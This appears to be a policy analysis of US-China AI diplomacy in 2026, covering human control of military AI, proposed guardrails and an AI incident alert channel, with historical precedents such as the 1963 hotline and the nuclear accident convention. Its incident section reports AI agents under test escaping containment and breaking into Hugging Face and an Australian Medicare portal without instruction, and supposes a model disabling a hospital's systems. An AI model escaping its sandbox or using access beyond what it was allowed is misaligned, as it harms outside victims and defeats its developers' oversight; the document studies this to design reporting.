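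Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. He was in the meeting, but he had an interest in making the trip look productive. The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

His wording also changed during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover everything from routing supplies to choosing targets. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. The last version is much narrower, because a general could approve an operation and then let AI choose every target.

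The American administration has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, a question Centrum.cz raises. Many armed forces already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage and to assess threats. Identifying a target and destroying it are separate decisions, but one can follow the other within seconds, so a person may have little time to check the machine's work.

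Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA he agreed that the two countries should keep some decisions in human hands. But he thought that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He pointed out that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. An officer who pauses to question every recommendation gives up that speed, so keeping the promise would be the greatest disadvantage in the situations it was made for.

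The nuclear understanding of 2024 was clearer because it concerned one easily recognised decision. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but without a definition of "major" or "involved", neither government could show that the other had broken it. His account is still plausible, because it is close to what Xi has said about human control and neither president had much reason to argue for letting machines start a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. UDN's list of attendees at the Shenzhen meeting includes no defence minister from either country, so the officials who would have to apply the understanding may not have been there.

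### The "minimum guardrails"

Reports that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" seem to come from an interview Trump gave NBC on 19 November. According to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), Trump said that he and Xi both thought some minimum restrictions on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what he meant by the minimum, he said they had not discussed definitions.

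Trump went a little further at the White House the next day, joking that super intelligence "may be too super" and saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". UDN reported that he also told Fox News they would work together on reasonable rules for AI. NPR found no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. The Chinese readout does not mention the subject.

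These remarks are best understood as a statement of what Trump intended, but they also mark a change in his position. At the White House in September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails, arguing that they might make the United States lose its lead. By November, he was facing a series of technology outages at home and had replaced his cyber director because of them. NPR mentions the outages as background, and they may have made some restrictions easier to defend.

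He still did not support international regulation. VOA quotes him at APEC describing AI as "almost completely good" while adding that "we have to be careful". It also quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". An arrangement between two presidents would fit those views better than rules negotiated by dozens of countries.

### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

It is not clear whether the dialogue met in November. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not describe a session, and neither Trump nor Bessent announced one in the remarks that journalists reported. Trump and Xi did discuss AI that month, and if the governments count that conversation as an exchange, they kept the promise they made in the September texts. But it would not normally count as a working session at which officials compare methods for testing models.

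The two governments have been more open about the Board of Trade, which they set up through the same diplomacy to negotiate tariff cuts. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced this six days later and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments could easily have announced an equivalent meeting on AI as a success in the same week. The lack of an announcement makes it somewhat less likely that one took place, although officials might prefer to keep a first technical meeting quiet.

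The incident channel is even harder to assess, but it was probably not yet operating when the two presidents met in Shenzhen. On 10 November the two sides had only agreed to establish it. Neither government has since said that it works, who would answer a message, or whether they have tested it. A government might reasonably keep some details secret, such as how to contact its duty officers. But it could announce that the line was open without revealing anything sensitive, and an announcement in Shenzhen would have suited both presidents.

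### Talks between experts

American and Chinese researchers and former officials can also discuss AI without representing their governments, in what diplomats call "track two" dialogues. Participants can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and then brief their governments privately. The Chinese safety association's side event in Paris and the expert panel that graded AI companies in 2026 were similar but looser contacts.

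The influence of such contacts on the agreements of 2026 is difficult to trace. China's list of results credits the two heads of state, and Bessent credited Trump's direction. Governments have little reason to thank outsiders in documents like these, so the lack of credit doesn't prove much. The agreed wording doesn't help either, because a phrase like "risks and benefits" is too common to have an identifiable author. Bessent's proposal to compare testing practices is more specific, and is a more likely place to look for the influence of researchers, who have far more experience of such comparisons than treasury officials do.

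### The next meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The setting suits private bargaining between the two countries. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had cut back the G20's own agenda and was treating the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents' meeting.

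The two governments will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. They have yet to settle the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results. The incident channel should be easier to agree on than chip controls or shared rules on AI, since it requires only two offices that can reach each other and an understanding of when to call.

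The new Congress that takes office in January could make the dialogue politically harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips. The action plan that the presidents ordered in Shenzhen could give the dialogue a timetable before January, but neither government has said whether the plan will cover AI.

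## What the AI incidents of 2026 would demand of an incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up an incident channel, but have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Two cases from the summer of 2026 give some idea of what the channel would have to handle. In both, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers without any human telling them to, while the American company OpenAI was training or testing them. The cases show what a warning has to achieve, but not how the two governments would treat each other, because neither case involved a Chinese developer or victim.

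### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and data. On 11 July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI began running code on Hugging Face's servers, and over the next few days they obtained login credentials and some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

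OpenAI discovered its part later. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation that linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

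OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. One of its teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff who received another alert decided the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Hugging Face therefore knew about the damage but not its source, while OpenAI had records of the source but didn't know about the damage. If the two companies had been in rival countries, their governments would have had to work together to match the damage to its source.

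### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Information Age that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

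The warning was very slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day and began handling the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

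| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 July | 19 June |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July (9 days later) | By 12 August (up to 54 days later) |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July (10 days later) | 10 September (83 days later) |
| Head of government's office informed | – | 19 September (92 days later) |

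The Medicare dates are all in Australian time. Counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email would wrongly give 84 days.

Word of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it sent the email, and the last nine inside the Australian government. A faster line between governments could not have shortened the first period. It could have shortened the rest only if OpenAI had told the US government and the US government had passed the warning to someone senior in Canberra.

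OpenAI's email described the weakness and what the model had read, and offered a briefing and evidence. But Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports should be prompt, thorough and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these counts, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Officials running a US-China channel would do well to adopt the same rule, because otherwise each side could justify weeks of silence by saying that it was still investigating.

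### How common such incidents are

These two cases are not enough to estimate how often AI agents break into computer systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted it to review billions of agent runs. It is now checking tests back to November 2025 and may well find more breaches.

By 18 September OpenAI had disclosed six further incidents outside Australia. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face news, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Incidents could have become more frequent, or companies could just have started searching for them. The companies involved are American, but that is no evidence that Chinese agents behave better, since Chinese developers may have looked less closely or published less.

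The figures will improve, but slowly. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will report on serious AI incidents that companies and the public report to it, according to CalMatters (2025). It will count only incidents serious enough to fall under the state's law, so the Hugging Face incident would not have been included.

### What companies must tell their own governments

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He evidently thinks neither country's present rules are enough.

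The Hugging Face incident supports him on the American side. A California law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway and has since asked California for a tougher law.

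A report to California might not reach Washington, either. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the state pass a report to the federal government, but the state must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law also keeps the reports out of public records. Confidentiality is reasonable, because companies will admit more if competitors can't read their reports, and an alert doesn't need publicity. But 15 days is far too long for an alert, since the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to The Next Web.

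The European Union has a more general rule in Article 55 of its AI Act, which requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, whereas the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal research only. A regulator might still argue that the duty covered some of the incident, because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has not described as internal-only.

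California's rules partly cover unreleased models. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, which accepts them confidentially. Such a summary might show that a company was worried about its agents, but no one would learn from it that those agents had just broken into a hospital's computer systems.

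In China, several ministries and regulators share responsibility for AI, so it is less clear who would receive a report and how quickly it would reach the officials who talk to Washington. Chinese regulators supervise companies closely and could probably get answers fast, but like the Americans, they would first have to learn that something had happened. Ordinary cybersecurity rules may help in all three places, although they tend to put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the break-in, and the developer whose agent caused it may be in another country.

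### Three possible thresholds

In September Bessent said the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the alerts would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that did serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forced a hospital to close. Triolo thought one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

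These thresholds would give quite different results, as the table shows for Chan's hospital example and the two real cases. The real cases are altered so that the developer is in one of the two countries and the victim is in the other.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Hospital shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat to national security (US proposal) | Possibly | Probably not | Unclear |
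| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Triolo's trigger has the advantage that the developer's government can apply it using the company's own records. A threshold based on harm depends on information that the victim's government has but the developer's government doesn't. For example, the company's records may show that an agent entered a server in Ohio, but they won't show that surgeons then had to cancel operations.

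However, Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts, most of them about break-ins as minor as the one in Australia. Officials who receive a dozen trivial warnings may be slow to read the next one. The two governments could avoid this by using the thresholds as levels of urgency, sending a routine written notice for unauthorised access and calling immediately about serious harm.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government can be expected to report an accident, but it can hardly be expected to report an attack it ordered. It could still use the channel to warn about attacks by criminals or to deny involvement in an attack.

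### A hypothetical case: a Chinese model and an American hospital

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer is testing an agent that is supposed to stay inside the company's network. The agent gets out, enters an Ohio hospital's computers and disables the appointment and laboratory systems. Nobody at the company intended this or knows about it yet.

The hospital would detect the failure within minutes but would probably suspect criminals. The developer would have a record of what its agent did but, like OpenAI, might not look at it for weeks. The two governments have not said publicly whether they will ask companies to look for such incidents, or when the warning period begins. If it begins only when the company discovers the problem, a government could keep its promise and still warn the other side two months after the incident.

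The situation would be even harder if the developer had published the model for anyone to download. A criminal in a third country could then run it, and the developer would have no record of its use. Bessent spoke of each government reporting serious incidents that involve its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two sides would need to settle, among other things, whether a Chinese model on someone else's computer still counts as China's.

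Suppose the developer finds out on the second day. For the alert system to work, the developer then has to tell the Chinese government, but the bilateral agreement, as published, places no duty on companies. The developer would have good reasons to hesitate, since an admission could lead to American lawsuits or sanctions. An admission might also look like proof of bad intentions, because on 8 September 2026 three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the alert system would be effective. In this case, that lack could stop the process before either government knew what had happened.

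Officials in Beijing would next have to decide, without a published definition, whether the incident was serious enough to report. A hospital is a fairly easy case under Chan's threshold, as long as Beijing knows it is a hospital. If Beijing has only a list of network addresses, it might wait for more information. Washington could help by asking first, since it would know about the damage. The agreement does not rule out such questions, but neither government has said it would have to answer them.

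To send the message, someone in Beijing needs an address or telephone number, and someone in Washington has to be on duty to receive it. The governments have not named anyone for either job. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were how the two sides defined an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulatory bodies. In the Australian case, technical staff who understood OpenAI's email could have acted on it the same morning. Instead, it sat in an inbox for more than a day, and people then spent four more days checking whether the weakness was real.

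A useful first message could be short. It would give the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, whether the agent was still active and whom to call, and it would state that nobody had ordered an attack. This would reveal little about how the model works. The governments have not published a format for such a message or said how much of this information it should contain.

American officials would then have to decide whether to believe it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other "a deliberate attack was not underway". Hugging Face's chief executive was soon confident that OpenAI had meant no harm, but the two companies were working together, and outside investigators later published their findings. Washington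 would have no such access to a Chinese company. The best evidence would be the instructions engineers gave the agent and the record of its actions, but these might also reveal what the model could do and what the company was working on. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The public agreement includes nothing on evidence or confidentiality.

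Technical staff on both sides could agree beforehand on what a minimal, edited record looks like. Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals no sensitive details. The staff would also have to practise, because an edited record is easy to fake and American testers with no experience of Chinese records would be unlikely to notice.

The response is urgent in a different way, because the hospital needs to block the agent whether or not Washington accepts the explanation. The developer would have to shut the agent down and cancel any access it had gained, while American officials passed the technical details to the hospital. The governments have not said what either side should do after an alert or who would decide on a public statement. If the hospital announced a Chinese cyberattack while diplomats were still talking, pressure on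 Washington to retaliate could grow quickly. Sisson's rule would probably keep the case away from the presidents at first, since one hospital is not comparable to a nuclear command system. But if officials came to suspect a deliberate attack, they would presumably call the leaders anyway.

### Countries outside the channel

A US-China channel would not by itself have warned Australia about the Medicare breach. The developer was American and the victim Australian, so even under the broadest of the three thresholds, neither the US nor China would have had a reason to contact the other. If the US had messaged China anyway, the message would not have reached Australia.

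Australia is an American ally, and both countries' AI safety institutes belong to the institute network. Yet Information Age's timeline contains no warning from the US government or from another institute, and the Australian institute heard about the breach from its own government. The network exists to compare testing methods, and nobody had given it the job of passing on alerts.

For most countries, contact with the companies may be more useful than a place in the US-China channel, because they have few or no frontier developers but many hospitals and government websites that an agent can reach. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately and would support mandatory reporting. The company also offered in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia has set up a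 task force to look for gaps in its reporting laws, and plans to pass an AI safety law in early 2027. Such a law could help with a company that does business in Australia, but less with one that has no office there and doesn't answer letters.

Governments could also warn one another more widely, as they do under the international convention on nuclear accidents. The US-China channel might make this harder if the two governments promised each other confidentiality to protect company secrets. A US official who learned from China about a dangerous AI agent might then need Chinese permission before warning Australia. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing at the start that either may pass on whatever a third country needs to protect itself.

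## How earlier two-country channels related to multilateral talks

Some earlier warning lines and agreements between rival governments on dangerous technology were connected to a larger international forum. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the Washington-Moscow hotline at a disarmament conference. Washington and Beijing reached an agreement on commercial hacking, and a larger group of governments adopted much of its wording weeks later. Governments wrote a treaty on nuclear accidents that was open to every state, without starting from a two-country agreement.

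### The hotline of 1963

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Geneva to connect their capitals by a direct line. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament had met in that city since the previous year. The signatories, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, were their countries' acting representatives to the committee, according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in the Federation of American Scientists' archive.

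The idea had also come before the committee. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* describes an American draft disarmament treaty of April 1962, which proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet Union suggested something similar in July, but would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme. After the Cuban missile crisis in October showed that the two leaders badly needed a quick way to talk, the United States gave the committee a list of measures that governments could adopt one at a time, including links between capitals. The American and Soviet delegates reached an agreement six months later.

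The final hotline was narrower than the version in the draft treaty. It connected only Washington and Moscow, leaving out the UN Secretary-General, and each government ran its own end of the line. The Kennedy administration's *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) still presented it as a step in disarmament. But the two governments negotiated later improvements without the disarmament committee. They agreed on satellite circuits in 1971 through a working group in their bilateral talks on strategic weapons, and on a fax link in 1984 after meetings in Moscow and Washington.

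The hotline was outside the committee by the tests used for the AI summits, because the committee neither set it up nor supervised it. The two shared delegates and drafts at first, but that link then faded.

During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington used the line to keep Moscow from misunderstanding US fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again during the 1973 war. FAS concludes that it proved its worth. The two governments kept upgrading the line, which supports this conclusion, but nobody can know whether either war would have gone differently without it.

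This would be harder to repeat at an AI summit. The disarmament committee had standing delegations that could work on one proposal for half a year, whereas the longest AI summit so far lasted five days. The hotline also needed no definition of an emergency. In its paper to the committee, the United States said it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. That is sensible for heads of government, who can recognise a crisis, but it suits an AI incident channel less well, because the people deciding whether to send a warning may be duty officers looking at a report from a company.

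### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

No multilateral forum helped create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in Washington and Moscow that send each other official notices. The idea came from a working group started by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner. Its 1983 report called for centers that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023). The senators' case grew stronger that autumn, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles and Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a real attack.

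Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to explore the idea of nuclear risk reduction centers when they met in Geneva in November 1985. Richard Perle of the Defense Department and Robert Linhard of the White House led the American side in the final talks in May 1987, opposite the Soviet ambassador Alexei Obukhov (Reagan Library, 1987). The two governments signed the agreement that September, and the centers opened on 1 April 1988 (FAS).

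The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 8 March 1988* (1988) records that the United States sent the Conference the finished text three weeks before the opening. The Conference had begun as the Eighteen-Nation Committee, according to the notes to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). Its members could read the agreement but had no say in it. Governments could easily link a bilateral channel to a forum this way, but the forum would gain little influence.

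The senators had wanted the centers to host talks on nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. The two governments settled for an office that passes on notices required by other agreements, beginning with notices of missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think this narrower role helped the centers grow. An office that only exchanges notices can handle those for a new treaty without the governments having to renegotiate its purpose.

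By 1997 the American center was also handling notices for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Vienna Document on military confidence-building and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It began exchanging cyber notices with Russia in 2013. The center now exchanges messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements. In 2022 it handled about 5,000 treaty notices, roughly 2,900 under multilateral agreements and 2,100 under treaties with Russia alone, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

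The Washington-Moscow line, however, stayed separate from the links used for multilateral treaties. The American center sends and receives notices under the Vienna Document through a network belonging to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It also set up separate links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the State Department's introduction to the 1987 agreement that created the centers. Other agreements did use the same office, with its trained staff, translators and standard message formats. Russia likewise had its own center handle notices under agreements with China and three Central Asian countries.

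### Did the centers reduce the danger?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that little public evidence shows the centers prevented an accidental war, and that the number of messages doesn't measure risk. They rely mainly on two episodes. In one, on 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's line to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

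In 1995, by contrast, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the officers watching for missiles. Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That seems likely, because the center is in the defence ministry, but it is a guess. Gottemoeller also negotiated the New START treaty, which accounts for the largest share of the center's notices, so she is not a neutral judge of the center's value.

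The evidence for the centers' reliability is stronger. Staff test the line every two hours. Messages continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the two governments still used the centers to announce missile launches after Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices under that treaty until June, hoping Russia would resume its own.

The centers grew because arms-control treaties kept adding to their work. An AI incident channel could copy their staffing, tests and fixed formats fairly easily, but it would have less to send. A government owns its missiles and knows in advance when it will launch one, and a treaty specifies which details it must report. Private companies hold most of the facts about an AI incident, and no treaty obliges the United States or China to report one.

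### Climate: wording that reached the Paris Agreement

Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' post-2020 climate targets in November 2014, while nearly every government was negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. In September 2015 they issued a joint statement setting out a common vision for the Paris conference (Wu and Zhang, 2015, *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft*). They also promised to work together and with other countries to make the conference a success, according to the Chinese list of results in China Daily (2015).

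Obama and Xi added "in light of different national circumstances" to the older UN principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". In practice, the older principle put heavier duties on rich countries. The added words made it easier to argue that a country's duties should change as it grew richer. The leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, repeated the whole formula in their November 2015 communiqué (G20, 2015), and negotiators put almost the same words into the Paris Agreement a month later.

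This is fairly good evidence that the two presidents influenced the text, but weaker evidence that they made the agreement possible. Other governments had their own reasons to want a deal, and more than 160 parties had already submitted targets by the time of the G20 summit. The United States has since left the agreement twice, both times under President Trump.

The climate announcement was a joint political statement, so it provides little guidance on how to run a warning line. It also fed into the UN climate talks, a much stronger process than the AI summits, with a founding treaty, a secretariat and a deadline. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a phrase about AI risk in 2026, they would have no comparable negotiation to bring it to.

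### Commercial hacking: from two governments to twenty in 52 days

Obama and Xi also reached an understanding on hacking in September 2015. Obama had called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. The understanding did not rule out ordinary spying on governments, which both countries wanted to continue.

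The two countries also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, and to have senior officials meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the responses. The agreement resembles the 2026 arrangements more than any of the nuclear cases do, because it involved the same two countries and combined a dialogue with requests about particular incidents.

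On 16 November, 52 days after the announcement, the G20 leaders affirmed in Antalya that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (ICT is information and communications technology). This language deliberately resembled the agreement between Obama and Xi. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) presents it as "building on" that agreement, and the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* reports that Obama said the United States had drafted the norms.

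The G20 leaders changed the two governments' statement of what they "will" not do into one about what countries "should" not do. Their communiqué also left out answering requests for help and holding regular meetings. A promise is easier to extend to twenty members than a procedure for handling incidents, which depends on named officials who know whom to call.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that it was seeing far fewer break-ins by groups it suspected of operating from China. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so other pressures must have played a part, possibly the reorganisation of the Chinese military or American indictments. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama was also threatening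 sanctions when he announced the deal. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise.

Outsiders can count break-ins, but they often cannot tell who ordered them or whether a company profited. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, and hackers may have become harder to spot. The G20's endorsement added no inspectors or penalties. It mainly meant that China had now made the promise to more governments, which could make breaking it slightly more embarrassing.

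The United States and China would have to agree on something more specific about AI than "risks and benefits" before other countries could copy it. The hacking agreement named a particular act that governments would not commit. Governments do not choose to have AI accidents, so a promise never to have one would mean little. A promise to report accidents would be easier to extend to a larger group of countries.

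### Calls that went unanswered

American and Chinese officials have had trouble reaching each other even with a hotline in place. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, but American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to discuss the collision.

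By February 2023, the US and Chinese defence ministries had had their own telephone link for about 15 years. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, saying the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Calls in 2001 may have gone unanswered because the Chinese system was too slow to decide who should speak, whereas in 2023 Chinese leaders decided not to speak. Better equipment would not have solved either problem. Neither line was connected to a multilateral forum, and such a connection probably would not have led Chinese officials to answer.

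Gottemoeller and Zhukov offer a partial explanation by describing the Chinese government as not used to routine communications without constant oversight from above. As a remedy, they suggest the kind of notices exchanged by the risk reduction centers, which are in effect authorised in advance, so staff can send one without asking a minister to make a call. This might work for a factual AI warning, such as a list of the addresses an agent had used, but it would not have helped Austin, who wanted to talk to a minister.

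China is not always silent, and it has some experience with routine notices. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, it exchanges military data with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, and it has a separate agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches. An accidental break-in by an AI system might also be easier to discuss than a collision or a balloon incident, provided that neither side suspected an attack.

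### Nuclear accidents: a treaty from the start

The explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across borders. Governments then negotiated a treaty on warning other countries of nuclear accidents through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The negotiations took four months, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Governments adopted the treaty on 26 September, and it took effect a month later.

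Once the Chernobyl disaster had created the political will, governments were able to move quickly, partly because much of the preparation was already done. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, they had thought a binding treaty would take too long and decided to develop voluntary guidance first. In 1985, the IAEA published guidelines on which nuclear events to report.

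The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) settles several questions that remain open for the US-China incident channel:

| Question | Rule in the nuclear convention |
|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state |
| How quickly? | "Forthwith", with further details promptly afterwards |
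| Who receives it? | States that may be affected, and the IAEA |
| What does it contain? | Time, place, facility, likely cause and expected spread, as far as the government knows them |
| Who answers? | A named contact point in each country, available at all times |
| What about secrets? | Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender marks it confidential |

Governments may send a warning directly or through the IAEA, which then informs other governments. They may also make two-country arrangements on the same subject, so two rivals can have a direct line as well as a duty to warn everyone.

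The convention now has 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Four of these are international organisations. The IAEA runs a centre that can act on messages at any hour. It also organises exercises, including one in 2005 in which governments and international bodies practised their response to a simulated emergency at a Romanian power plant.

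### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

These arrangements produced no warning in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations in at least fourteen European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally present in the air. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, wrote in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the convention required the source country to do so.

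Scientists had to infer the cloud's source from measurements. The IAEA collected about 400 readings from its members, and French researchers used such data in models of how air moves. They found that the cloud had most probably come from the southern Urals in Russia. No one accepted responsibility, and the operators of Mayak, a nuclear complex in that area, denied being the source, Physics Today reported. An international commission examined the case but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted.

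This was less clearly a breach than ASN's wording suggests. A government must report a release only if it could matter for radiological safety in another state, and ASN itself found no health risk in France or the other European countries. Even under this careful definition, the state responsible, if it knew about the release, might have argued that it had no duty to report it.

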